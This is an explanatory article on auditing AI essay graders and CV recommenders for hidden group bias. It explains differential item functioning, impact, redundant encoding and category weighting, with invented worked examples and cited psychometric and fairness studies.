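# Auditing AI graders and recommenders for group bias hidden in neutral task categories

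## What a gap between groups can and cannot show

An automated evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends people or their work. Teachers use such systems to mark written answers, and recruiters use them to sort applicants. The results usually appear under headings that mention no demographic group, such as "written explanation" or "leadership skill". Each heading is a task category, a set of items or skills grouped by content or format. Results within a task category can still differ between women and men, or between native speakers and people who learned the language later, and an auditor then has to work out what the difference means. One statistical idea for doing this is differential item functioning (DIF), which psychometricians, the specialists in how tests measure, developed to check exam questions one at a time.

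Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, tested several AI graders on 116 short answers by ninth-grade students in Hamburg. The students had to explain why one astronaut cannot hear another shouting across empty space, and why the voice comes through faintly once their helmets touch. Two of the graders were OpenAI language models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received a scoring scheme in the prompt and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for its physics. GPT-4.1 matched a human expert's score 72.5% of the time, gave a lower score 23.0% of the time and gave a higher score 4.5% of the time.

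A hypothetical recruitment site uses a recommender model that estimates a "leadership skill" score from each CV and shortlists the highest scorers for the recruiter.

AI graders and recommenders do not need a field for gender, ethnicity or first language. Their other inputs can still reveal a person's group, which is called redundant encoding. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises essay-scoring research in which writing style can do this. Redundant encoding is a problem for fairness through unawareness, the view that a system is fair if the group label is not among its inputs.

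### Impact and DIF

The construct is the ability or quality that a score should measure. For the astronaut question, it is an understanding of how sound travels. It does not include the quality of a student's German, and the Hamburg expert rated the physics without regard to the language. For the shortlist, the construct is leadership, which is much harder to define.

An auditor also has to specify which groups are being compared. The focal group is the one whose treatment the auditor is checking, and the reference group is the comparison. At the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the large American testing organisation behind much of this work, the focal group is generally Black, Asian American, Hispanic, Native American or female test-takers, and the reference group is white or male test-takers, according to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003). A check can still find that an item favours the focal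 group.

Suppose the two groups get different results. Part of the difference may be impact, a difference between the groups in the construct itself: one group had better physics teaching, say, so more of its members understand sound. Part may be DIF, where people of equal standing on the construct have different chances of success on an item depending on their group. Write Y = 1 for success and θ (theta) for a person's standing on the construct. An item shows DIF if, at some value of θ,

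P(Y = 1 | θ, focal group) ≠ P(Y = 1 | θ, reference group)

where the upright bar means "given". On an exam, success is a correct answer. With an automated evaluator it is full marks from the grader or a place on the shortlist. To solve a 2019 New York algebra question that Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, discuss, students had to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Someone still learning English may have the algebra and lack the words, and will then do worse on that question than an equally good algebra student who grew up with them.

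Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, use "impact" to mean a difference in the construct, as above, but some textbooks use it to mean the raw gap in success rates, which is what needs explaining.

The next two tables use invented numbers and treat everyone's ability as known. In the first, a grader marks one "written explanation" item for 1,000 students from each group.

| Understanding | Reference students | Reference, full marks | Focal students | Focal, full marks |
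|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 30 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| Middle | 300 | 180 (60%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| High | 600 | 540 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 1,000 | 450 (45%) |

The raw gap is 30 points, but there is no DIF, because students with the same understanding do equally well whichever group they belong to. The whole gap comes from the groups having different numbers of students at each level of understanding.

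In the second table the recruitment site decides whom to shortlist.

| Leadership | Reference candidates | Reference, shortlisted | Focal candidates | Focal, shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| Middle | 300 | 180 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| High | 200 | 160 (80%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1,000 | 540 (54%) |

Both groups have a 54% success rate, so an auditor who looks only at overall rates will pass the system, even though at every level the focal group's success rate is ten points lower than that of equally good reference-group candidates. At the reference group's rates, 640 focal candidates would have made the shortlist instead of 540. The overall rates hide this penalty because the focal group is stronger. If another hundred focal candidates were at the high level instead of the low one, the group's overall rate would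 rise to 58%, ahead of the reference group, with the ten-point penalty still in place. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Real test data show both patterns, though less starkly. In *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyses a 31-question maths test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On eight questions, the male students' success rate was more than five percentage points higher. When Briggs compared students with similar total scores, six of those eight showed negligible DIF. Question 26 is typical of the six: 36.2% of males and 30.3% of females got it right, but among students with similar totals the odds of success were nearly the same for both sexes (a ratio of 1.10). Question 12 had a raw gap of only 3.1 points but moderate DIF, both in the female students' favour. A five-point limit on raw gaps would have sent six questions to review for little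 reason and missed one of the three with moderate DIF.

All of this depends on the matching variable, the measure used to judge which test-takers are equally able. In Briggs's analysis, it was the total score on the same 31 questions. If every question were biased against female students, their totals would also be too low, and no comparison within the test could separate bias from impact. An expert's rating can sometimes replace the total, but it is not obvious what could do so for "leadership".

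In the Hamburg study, the expert's scores for language and for physics understanding were moderately correlated (r = 0.50), so even a flawless grader would have given the weaker writers lower marks on average. That part of the gap is impact. Feser and Tschisgale therefore held the expert's physics rating constant and asked whether weaker writers were still more likely to get too low a score. They were in all eleven systems tested, two language models and nine conventionally trained scoring systems, though the association was statistically significant in only five. Each one-point drop on a five-step language scale was associated with odds of under-scoring 1.3 to 3.9 times as high. All eleven systems marked the same 116 answers to a single question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate studies would be. The study also compared stronger and weaker writers rather than demographic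 groups, though multilingual students are the obvious people to worry about.

Human scores can serve the same purpose for essays. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites ETS research that found ChatGPT scored Asian American students' writing 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a scale from 1 to 6. For white, Black and Hispanic students, the gap was 0.9 points. Most of the 1.1-point gap comes from ChatGPT grading every group more harshly than humans do, and only the remaining 0.2 points bear on group treatment.

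Finding DIF does not settle whether an item is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer on a licensing test for nurses, which women may find easier than equally knowledgeable men. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be on a test of general knowledge. The absence of DIF does not make a gap acceptable either. The students in the first table may have had very unequal schooling, which a DIF analysis does not measure.

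### The item response curve

The tables divide ability into three levels, but ability varies continuously, so a plot suits it better. The horizontal axis shows ability, increasing from left to right, and the vertical axis shows the chance of success on one item, from 0 to 1. For a sound item, the line starts near the bottom, climbs most steeply in the middle and levels off near the top, like a stretched S. Psychometricians call this line the item response curve, or item characteristic curve, and item response theory supplies equations for it.

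An item without DIF has one curve for everybody, while an item with DIF has a separate curve for each group. Impact changes only where people fall along the horizontal axis, with more of one group to the right and more of the other to the left.

Briggs plots an example in which the two curves have the same shape but the focal group's sits further to the right. At the zero point of the ability scale, a reference-group member has a 50% chance of success and a focal-group member 28%. Two units higher, the chances are 92% and 81%, and two units below zero, they are 8% and 3%. The gap in percentage points shrinks towards both ends because neither curve can go below 0% or above 100%. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the gap is constant, which defines uniform DIF.

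With non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF), the gap between equally able people from different groups changes with ability. In Briggs's second plot, the reference group has a steep curve and the focal group a flat one, and they cross at zero, where everyone has a 50% chance of success. Two units above zero, the reference group's chance is 95% and the focal group's is 77%. Two units below, the chances are 5% and 23%. If both groups have the same distribution of ability, symmetrical around zero, each has an overall success rate of 50%, even though the item has large DIF at both ends of the scale.

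### Where DIF came from

William Angoff dated the first serious studies of "item bias" to the 1960s, when researchers wanted to test the claim that Black and Hispanic students scored well below white students mainly because the questions dealt with things outside minority cultures.

Cleary and Hilton (1966), in *An Investigation of Item Bias*, went beyond plain pass rates and defined bias as an interaction between item and group, meaning that the gap between groups is wider on some questions than on others. This definition has the advantage that a constant gap across the test does not count against any single question. But some questions separate strong students from weak ones better than others do. If the groups differ in ability, those questions will show a wider gap even when no question has differential item functioning (DIF).

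In *Item-Race Interaction on a Test of Scholastic Aptitude*, Angoff and Ford (1971) compared samples of Black and white students in Georgia who had taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT college-admission test, in 1970. They matched students on maths scores for the verbal questions and on verbal scores for the maths questions. Matching reduced the item-by-race differences, which suggests that some of what had looked like a fault in particular questions was a difference in ability. Lord (1977), in *A Study of Item Bias, Using Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, applied item response curves to the problem.

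A lawsuit brought raw pass rates back into use. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black individuals had sued ETS and the director of the Illinois insurance department over the licensing exam for insurance agents. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reports that, under the settlement, ETS was to favour questions that at least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered correctly, and on which the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. It could use other questions only when the preferred ones ran short.

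Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped shape the settlement, argued that nobody had a plausible reason to choose a question with a large gap over one of the same content and difficulty with a small gap. ETS's general counsel replied that inferring bias from differing results was "an unwarranted inferential leap". Shapiro's point holds if the two questions measure the construct equally well, but questions of equal difficulty may not. A question on which strong and weak students do about equally well will show a small gap and measure very little, so the rule tends to favour questions that measure poorly. The rule also gives the wrong result for both of the invented tables. The grading item has no DIF but fails by 15 points, while the shortlisting decision passes easily despite a ten-point penalty at every level.

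*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the rule to real SAT questions. Judged by item response theory, the rule was ineffective at identifying biased items, and it risked making the tests less reliable and less valid.

By then ETS researchers had a better tool. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, compared the two groups' success on an item among test-takers with matching scores, using a method that medical statisticians had published in 1959. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, describe the Mantel-Haenszel procedure as the one ETS used to detect differential item functioning (DIF), and they start from the distinction between DIF and impact.

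## How a neutral task category comes to carry a group difference

"Word problems" is a category in most school maths tests, and nothing in the name refers to a demographic group. But a word problem takes reading as well as maths, so a group with more weak readers will do worse on word problems than its maths ability would predict.

Around 1990 several psychometricians, among them Ackerman in 1992 and Shealy and Stout in 1993, turned this observation into a general account of where DIF comes from. Ackerman and Ma (2025), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, set it out as follows. Write θ₁ for the ability that an item should measure and θ₂ for another ability that it happens to need. A person's chance of success depends on both. An auditor who matches people on θ₁ alone sees that chance averaged over whatever values of θ₂ occur in each group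 at that level of θ₁. The item shows DIF if the two averages differ:

E[P(Y = 1 | θ₁, θ₂) | θ₁, reference group] ≠ E[P(Y = 1 | θ₁, θ₂) | θ₁, focal group]

where E means the average over θ₂. Two conditions have to hold together, which Ackerman and Ma call a "perfect storm". The item must depend on θ₂, and the groups must differ in θ₂ among people with the same θ₁.

In a common model, the log-odds of success are 1.7 × (a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the student's maths and reading abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's dependence on each, and d is its easiness. Suppose an invented word problem has a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and d = 0, and all the students have exactly average maths ability (θ₁ = 0). If the reference students read half a unit above average and the focal students half a unit below, their chances of success are 60% and 40%. If the problem needed no reading (a₂ = 0), or if both groups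 read at the average level, each would have a 50% chance. The same equation applies to both groups, so the whole 20-point gap comes from reading.

The phrase "among people with the same θ₁" matters because overall averages can be misleading. Suppose reading and maths have a correlation of 0.7 and the same spread in both groups, and the focal group is one standard deviation behind in each. Among students matched on maths, the focal group is only 0.3 standard deviations behind in reading. If the focal group is instead one standard deviation behind in maths but level in reading, focal students will read 0.7 standard deviations better than the reference students who match them on maths, and word problems will show DIF in the focal group's favour.

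Ackerman and Ma also describe an exception to the "perfect storm". An item can still show differential item functioning (DIF) between two groups with identical abilities if the groups tend to solve it in different ways. When an automated grader does the scoring, the grader itself, its training data and the weights on each category can all add group differences unrelated to the task.

### An extra ability

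Whether a category also measures reading depends on who takes the test. Ackerman and Ma give the example of a maths test written at a fourth-grade reading level. Some fourth-graders cannot read that well, so their wrong answers may come from weak reading, weak maths or both. Among fifth-graders who read at or above that level, the same test measures mainly maths. An audit that found no DIF in one population of students may therefore not apply to another.

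Comparisons between countries fit this account. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) estimated country-related DIF in international tests and found the least in maths, somewhat more in science and the most in reading. The proposed reason is that maths items depend least on language and reading items most. Translation problems could produce the same order, so this evidence is only suggestive.

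A broad label can hide several abilities. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers people aged 16 to 65, has a category called "problem solving in technology-rich environments". *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (Hwangbo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its 14 items, in which people read email replies to a party invitation and drag each one into a folder for guests who can come or a folder for those who cannot. About half of the 1,340 American respondents got full marks. Someone who has rarely used email could find it easy to tell who is coming but fail at dragging the messages.

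Whether that is a fault depends on what the task is meant to measure. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) gives Roussos and Stout's 1996 terms, in which a further ability is "auxiliary" if the item is meant to measure it and a "nuisance" if not. The OECD wanted to know how well adults use digital tools, so skill with an email program is arguably auxiliary. If an employer used the same task to score "analytical thinking", that skill would be a nuisance.

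Test developers sometimes keep an auxiliary ability in a test even though it produces DIF. Burton and Burton describe the College Board's science tests, which need some maths. Women and non-Asian minority students take fewer advanced maths courses on average, and the maths is sometimes disproportionately hard for them. The developers avoid such questions when they can, but use them when necessary. The developer of an AI grader likewise has to decide whether to keep writing ability as part of the "written explanation" category before an audit can be useful.

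### Unevenly shared experience

Some categories draw on knowledge that people pick up outside the subject. Suk and Lyu discuss an SAT maths question from the 1980s about basketball, which had the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 test. About 27% more males than females answered it correctly. The comparison did not match students on maths ability, so part of the gap may be impact. Suk and Lyu cite the question to support a broader claim that sports and war settings tend to favour males, while questions about relationships or the humanities frequently favour females. A recruiter's "leadership skill" score could have the same problem if it gives credit for captaining a team or commanding a platoon but not for running a parents' association.

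The direction of such an effect is hard to guess, however. *Math items about real-world content lower test-scores of students* (Muskens, Frankenhuis and Borghans, 2024) found that maths questions about money, food and social relationships put children from poorer families at a disadvantage. It used data from an international maths test in 58 countries and measured social background by the number of books at home. Compared with children from the highest of five background groups who had the same overall score, children from the lowest group had odds of success on these questions 0.82 times as high in fourth grade and 0.84 times as high in eighth grade. This would lower a 50% chance of success to about 45%. The preregistered prediction was the opposite, that these questions would suit children from poorer families because they deal with such things as everyday problems.

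Muskens and colleagues suggest several explanations. Worries about money may take up a poor child's attention, a vivid example may make it harder to see the arithmetic, or the topic may remind children of a stigma. They did not test these explanations against one another. Any of them would mean that familiarity with a topic can hurt performance.

Question content also explains DIF less often than people tend to assume. Lin and Steedle's *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* reports that when questions show DIF in trials for the ACT, an American college-admission test, a diverse panel of subject experts looks for the cause and almost never finds one. Some of the maths questions contain only numbers and symbols. An auditor who reads through a category looking for content such as basketball will miss much of the DIF and will probably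 blame some harmless questions.

### The grader's response to style

A grader may treat answers unequally even if the tasks in a category are fair. When a grader is harsher or more lenient towards one group on work of equal quality, psychometricians call it differential rater functioning (DRF).

Style matters more in some task categories than in others. The answer to "What is 17 × 24?" is a number, while an explanation can be long or short, plain or formal. Suppose a grader adds 0.02 points to an explanation for every extra word, whether or not the word improves it, and ignores length in computation. If women's explanations are 20 words longer than equally good ones by men, women gain 0.4 points on explanation and nothing on computation. In the multidimensional account, wordiness is the second ability, and the grader makes scores depend on it.

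Human markers seem to do something like this. In *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats*, Shear reviews small studies of students' written answers in maths and reading. The researchers attributed part of the female students' advantage to longer and more detailed answers, even when the detail did not make the answers more correct. The Hamburg graders tended to under-score weak writers, which may be a similar effect of fluency rather than length. Researchers can test a language model for this effect by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

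### Skewed scores in the training data

Many automated graders learn from answers that people have already marked. Suppose the markers were fair on computation but took δ points too many off the focal group's written explanations. A model that minimises its squared error will predict the average human mark for answers that look alike. If the true quality of an answer is q and the model can read it from the text, the model's score will be

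q − δ × P(focal group | the answer)

because the markers took the points off only when the writer belonged to the focal group. Let δ be one point and the groups be the same size. If nothing in the answers gives a clue to the writer's group, the model takes half a point off everybody and there is no gap. If the writing style makes a typical focal student's answer 90% likely to be from the focal group, and a typical reference student's answer 10% likely, the model takes off 0.9 and 0.1 points. The gap is then 0.8 points on equal work, although the model never had a group label. How much of the markers' skew survives depends on how much the other inputs reveal about group.

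The usual accuracy check will not expose this. Developers normally compare the model's scores with human marks on answers it has not seen, and if the same markers gave those marks, copying their skew raises the model's measured accuracy. A grader that judged quality perfectly would be a whole point away from the human mark on every focal student's explanation. An auditor who used the markers' scores as the matching variable would also miss the skew.

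Markers who favour length would pass on that preference in this way, in the written categories but not in multiple choice. The recruitment site's equivalent is a "leadership" score trained on managers' past ratings. If managers underrated women's leadership but judged their technical skill fairly, only the leadership category would carry the difference.

### The weight of each category

Suppose group A averages 70 on explaining and 60 on computing, while group B averages 60 on explaining and 70 on computing. With equal weights, both groups average 65. If the developer gives explaining 80% of the weight and computing 20%, group A averages 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 and group B averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62. Even if every mark is correct, the new weights create a six-point gap. If the weighted scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points and the pass mark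 is 65, 62% of group A and 38% of group B pass.

In general, if explaining has a share w of the weight, the gap is 20w − 10 points in group A's favour. A developer may have good reasons for choosing 80%, for instance if the job is mostly explaining things to customers. Without such a reason, an arbitrary choice of w determines which group scores higher.

The weights also affect what a DIF analysis finds. Suppose an auditor matches people on their weighted total, with explaining weighted 80 and computing 20. If group A leads in explaining, group B must lead in computing by four times as much for the totals to be equal. The computing questions will therefore appear to have serious DIF, and the explaining questions very little. Reversing the weights would reverse this result.

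### Gender differences by format and content

Question format is a real example of weighting. Shear studied the maths and reading tests of PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, in 2009, 2012 and 2015. American males did relatively better on multiple-choice questions, and American females did relatively better on questions that required a written answer. The pattern recurred in 34 other countries and was larger on average in reading than in maths. The difference on a typical question was too small for routine DIF checks to flag. Small differences in the same direction can still add up across a category, which is a reason to test the category's items together as a bundle.

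*The Relationship Between Test Item Format and Gender Achievement Gaps* (Reardon, Kalogrides and colleagues, 2018) used the scores of roughly eight million fourth- and eighth-graders on American state tests. Format explained about 25% of the variation between states in the gender gap. According to Shear, the results imply that a wholly multiple-choice test would shift the gap towards males by about 0.10 standard deviations compared with one that is half multiple-choice. That shift is large compared with the gaps on the national tests for the same grades, where girls led by 0.18 to 0.30 standard deviations in reading between 2009 and 2019, and boys led by 0.02 to 0.06 in maths.

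Shear also looked at two states that replaced a mixed-format test with a multiple-choice one. The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means female students scored higher.

| State and year | Grade | Format | English gap | Maths gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2018 | 8 | Mixed | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Colorado, 2019 | 9 | Multiple choice | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Connecticut, 2015 | 11 | Mixed | 0.32 | 0.14 |
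| Connecticut, 2016 | 11 | Multiple choice | 0.10 | −0.03 |

The female lead in English fell by nearly half in Colorado and by more than two-thirds in Connecticut. The two tests differed in other ways too, and the Connecticut figures come from different students, so format may not account for all of the change. It is also unclear which format is fairer. Written answers may draw on deeper skills in which female students are stronger, or they may reward wordiness. Some researchers have suggested that males guess more while females skip questions, but this did not explain the overall difference in the studies Shear reviews.

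Patterns by content are less consistent. *Performance differences with and without differential item functioning* reviews earlier research and reports that DIF in cognitive tests generally favours males on mathematical skills and females on verbal ones. Within maths, one study found that single-step computation favoured females and higher-order thinking favoured males. But Taylor and Lee's 2012 analysis of Washington state tests, as Shear describes it, found that reasoning, problem-solving and graphing questions favoured females, while conceptual and procedural questions favoured males. The setting of a maths problem did not appear to matter.

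Most items show little DIF. Lin and Steedle analysed about 10,200 trial questions for the ACT, and roughly 94% had no notable DIF by gender or by race and ethnicity. Among the 3,361 maths questions, 116 showed slight to moderate DIF in favour of males and 54 in favour of females. Some of these flags must be false alarms, but those should fall about equally on both sides, so chance does not explain the two-to-one ratio. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict gender DIF from the wording of questions, but had few extreme cases to train them on. Only 0.6% of items had large DIF in each direction, which means that the odds of success for matched students differed by a factor of about 1.9 or more.

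### Easy and hard questions on the SAT

Difficulty is another neutral category, and it has been debated the longest. In *Examining the Relationship Between Differential Item Functioning and Item Difficulty*, Kulick and Hu (1989) analysed nine administrations of the SAT. Harder questions tended to favour Black, Hispanic and Asian American students over white students with matching scores, while easier questions tended to favour the white students. The relationship was stronger in the verbal sections than in maths, and it was weak when male and female students were compared.

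Freedle (2003), in *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias*, took this pattern as evidence that the test was biased. He attributed it to cultural familiarity. In earlier work with Kostin, he had concluded that easy verbal questions tended to involve concepts less familiar to minority students, and hard ones concepts more familiar to them. He proposed a Revised SAT (R-SAT) that would count only the hard questions. He calculated that it would cut the average gap between African American and white students by a third and raise some minority students' verbal scores by 200 to 300 points.

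Dorans, a researcher at ETS, which worked on the SAT, found that Freedle had mistakenly divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted each question, instead of by everyone who was given it. *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias* (Dorans, 2010) illustrates the effect with two equally able groups, each with 80% correct on an early question and 40% on a late one. In one group, half the students never reach the late question. Leaving them out doubles that group's success rate on it to 80% and makes it look stronger than the other group. When everyone was included, the differences that Freedle had used to justify the R-SAT shrank greatly.

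Dorans also objected to the remedy because a test can narrow the gap between groups by measuring less well, which was much the same problem with the Golden Rule settlement. For African American students, the hard half of the SAT verbal test had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the easy half.

In *Unfair Treatment* (2010), Santelices and Wilson addressed some of the technical criticisms, repeated the analysis on newer SAT data, and concluded that Freedle's claim still held. Their samples came from California and included only 700 to 900 African American students for each year's test. On one set of questions from 1999, the correlation between DIF and the proportion of students answering correctly was −0.41 in one sample and −0.14 in another. A negative correlation means that harder questions tend to favour African American students. Dorans recalculated it from about 228,000 white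 and 29,000 African American students nationwide and got −0.18. For the 1994 test it was −0.02.

The DIF was small. On the 78 verbal questions from 1999, African American students' success rates ranged from nine percentage points below those of white students with the same total score to six points above. Dorans argues that the size of DIF on each question matters, and that a correlation is weak evidence about fairness. He is right about individual questions, but Freedle was concerned with the balance between easy and hard ones. Matching on the total score forces DIF to average about zero, so a tilt against a group on easy questions always comes with a tilt towards it on hard ones. The total score cannot be used to tell which tilt is the distortion.

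The cause of the pattern is also in doubt. The College Board, which owns the SAT, pointed to weaker students guessing on hard questions. Kulick and Hu had found that differences in how often matched students left a question blank predicted DIF better than difficulty did, which suggests that test-taking habits contribute. The pattern may even arise without any DIF. Bolt and Liao (2025), in *Supplement to Bolt Liao*, simulated 40-question tests in which no question had DIF. When the groups differed widely in ability and the item response curves were strongly lopsided rather than S-shaped and symmetrical, the average correlation between difficulty and Mantel-Haenszel DIF was 0.64. When either condition was missing, it was close to zero. Lin and Steedle found no excess of false flags in their simulation, but it did not include lopsided curves of this kind.

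Santelices and Wilson later described the pattern as real in general but less prevalent than Freedle had reported. In *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits* (2015), they compared his remedy, the R-SAT, with the ordinary SAT among graduates of California public schools, some of whom had gone on to the University of California. The R-SAT did not significantly improve minority students' chances of admission or the prediction of how students did at college. It also did not significantly reduce the SAT's known tendency to predict higher college grades for African American and Hispanic students than they go on to earn.

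## How much the other inputs reveal about group

A CV without a name or gender still contains hundreds of details, such as a volunteer job, a favourite verb or a two-year gap between posts. Many of them are slightly more common in one group than in another. The textbook argument for redundant encoding is that a model can combine many weak clues into a strong one, even if no single detail reveals the group.

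### Adding up weak clues

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a CV yields a set of yes/no features, each of which is "yes" for 55% of group A and 45% of group B. Guessing a person's group from one feature is right 55% of the time. With 100 features, members of group A average 55 yeses and members of group B average 45. If the features are independent within each group, the number of yeses has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. Guessing "A" whenever the count is above 50 is then wrong only for people who are more than one standard deviation from their own group's average, toward the other group's. That is about 16% of people, so the guess is right 84% of the time. With 400 features, the averages are 220 and 180 and the standard deviation is about 10. The cut-off of 200 is two standard deviations from each average, and the guess is right 98% of the time.

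Enough independent clues can identify an applicant's group accurately because the distance between the groups' averages grows in proportion to the number of features, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number. But real clues overlap. An applicant who captained a football team probably also lists sport as an interest, so the second clue adds little to the first. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the spread soon grows as fast as the distance between the averages, and accuracy levels off.

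| Number of features | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 400 | 98% | 62% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 62% |

However many of these correlated features a model has, they are worth no more than ten independent ones.

The ceiling of 62% also depends on every feature leaning the same way. Suppose instead that half the features are more common in group A and half in group B, still with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. The correlation might come from CV length, since a longer CV makes every "yes" more likely. Subtracting one half's count from the other's cancels the effect of length, and 100 features then identify the group about 86% of the time. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, prove a general result for features that follow bell curves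 with the same covariance in every group. The accuracy depends on a distance D between the groups:

D² = (μ_A − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the groups' average feature values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a group. For two groups of equal size, the accuracy is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it approaches 100% as D grows. The theorem assumes that the model is given the true averages and covariances. A model that has to estimate them from limited data will do worse. The number of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how much they reveal about group, which has to be measured for each set of inputs.

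### Two meanings of the term

Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, distinguish two definitions of redundant encoding. Under the first, a model can predict the group from the other inputs with near certainty. Under the second, adding the group label changes no prediction:

P(Y | Z, R) = P(Y | Z)

where Y is the outcome, R is the group and Z stands for the other inputs. If the first holds perfectly, so does the second, because the label adds nothing new. But the second can hold without the first. A grader that marks "408" correct for 17 × 24 will do so whether or not it knows the student's first language, even though "408" reveals nothing about the student. Cheng and colleagues use the first definition for this reason.

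Many real cases probably lie in between. In the invented example, markers took one point too many off the focal group's written explanations. A model trained on their marks with the group label would copy the whole point. Without the label, the gap on equal work would shrink to about 0.55 points if the other inputs identified the group 84% of the time, and to about 0.09 points if they did so 62% of the time. Both figures assume that the evidence about group follows bell curves.

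Experiments that train models with and without the label test the second definition. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, did so on several datasets and found that models without the label could be almost as accurate while giving the groups more similar rates of favourable decisions. One of their cases is a model for assigning unemployed people to job training. If the other inputs had fully encoded the label, removing it would have changed nothing. (Whether a developer should remove it is a separate question.)

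*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a grader built on DistilBERT, a small language model. Without demographic labels, the grader showed bias by disability status and for students in the "two or more races/other" category. With the labels, it also showed bias by gender, socioeconomic status and English-learner status. The labels reduced its agreement with human marks too. The paper attributes this partly to how the model combined labels with text, so some of the new bias may come from a grader that was working badly.

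### Five million patient records

Cheng and colleagues tested the first definition on the health records of 5,178,620 American patients, most of them from family doctors. Among the patients, 75.5% had described themselves as white, 12.6% as Hispanic, 9.0% as Black, 2.2% as Asian, 0.5% as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 0.2% as Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict race using 80% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

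They started with 21 features, which are statistics, mostly from the census, on how each patient's first name, surname and neighbourhood relate to race. A patient called Smith, for instance, has a 71% chance of being white and a 23% chance of being Black, while a patient called Lopez has a 93% chance of being Hispanic. The researchers then added the rest of the record in five steps, for a total of 1,232 features.

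The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. Precision is the share of patients assigned to a group who really belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members whom the model finds. The micro average counts every patient equally, so white patients dominate it, while the macro average counts every group equally.

| Inputs added at each step | Features added | Micro average | Macro average | Recall for Black patients |
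|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and neighbourhood | 21 | 0.933 | 0.585 | 40.1% |
| Age, gender, marital status, state | 62 | 0.939 | 0.598 | 42.5% |
| Language preference, tobacco use | 12 | 0.940 | 0.602 | 42.7% |
| Insurance, number of visits | 32 | 0.942 | 0.610 | 43.4% |
| Allergies, immunisations, vital signs | 48 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 43.6% |
| Diagnoses and procedures | 1,057 | 0.944 | 0.621 | 44.2% |

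The last 1,211 features raised the share of patients whose race the model predicted correctly (the micro average) only from 88.1% to 89.2%, compared with 75.5% for always guessing "white". The choice of features should also have favoured redundant encoding, because the researchers kept the 1,000 diagnosis codes, out of more than 68,000, that were most informative about race in the training data.

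A better method helped more than extra data did. The standard way of estimating race from names and addresses assumes that a person's name and neighbourhood are unrelated once race is known. With five racial categories, it had a macro average of 0.597. The random forest raised this to 0.666 using the same names and neighbourhoods.

The averages conceal large differences between groups. Even with the full record, the model correctly identified the race of 97% of white patients but 44% of Black patients and only 7% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. That 7% was about double the share identified from names and neighbourhoods, so the extra features mattered far more for this small group than the micro average suggests.

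This is good evidence against the idea that enough data will always reveal a person's race. But a recruitment site that reads names and addresses could still infer race, because those inputs carried most of the information in this study. Without them, the model improved as the researchers added the other features, but it never performed as well as it did with names and neighbourhoods alone. Deleting the race field but keeping surnames therefore removes very little information about race.

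Cheng and colleagues warn that their results do not rule out redundant encoding in other settings. They also used little of the free text in the records, whereas an AI grader processes all the text it is given. They searched the free text for terms such as "tobacco" or "penicillin" and turned the matches into yes/no features.

### X-rays, clinical notes and mortgages

Other kinds of medical data seem to reveal more. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, studied whether models can predict patients' self-reported race from images. According to Cheng and colleagues, the AUROC for X-rays was 0.91 to 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. If the two groups are the same size and their scores are bell-shaped, 0.91 corresponds to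 guessing correctly about 83% of the time and 0.99 to about 95%.

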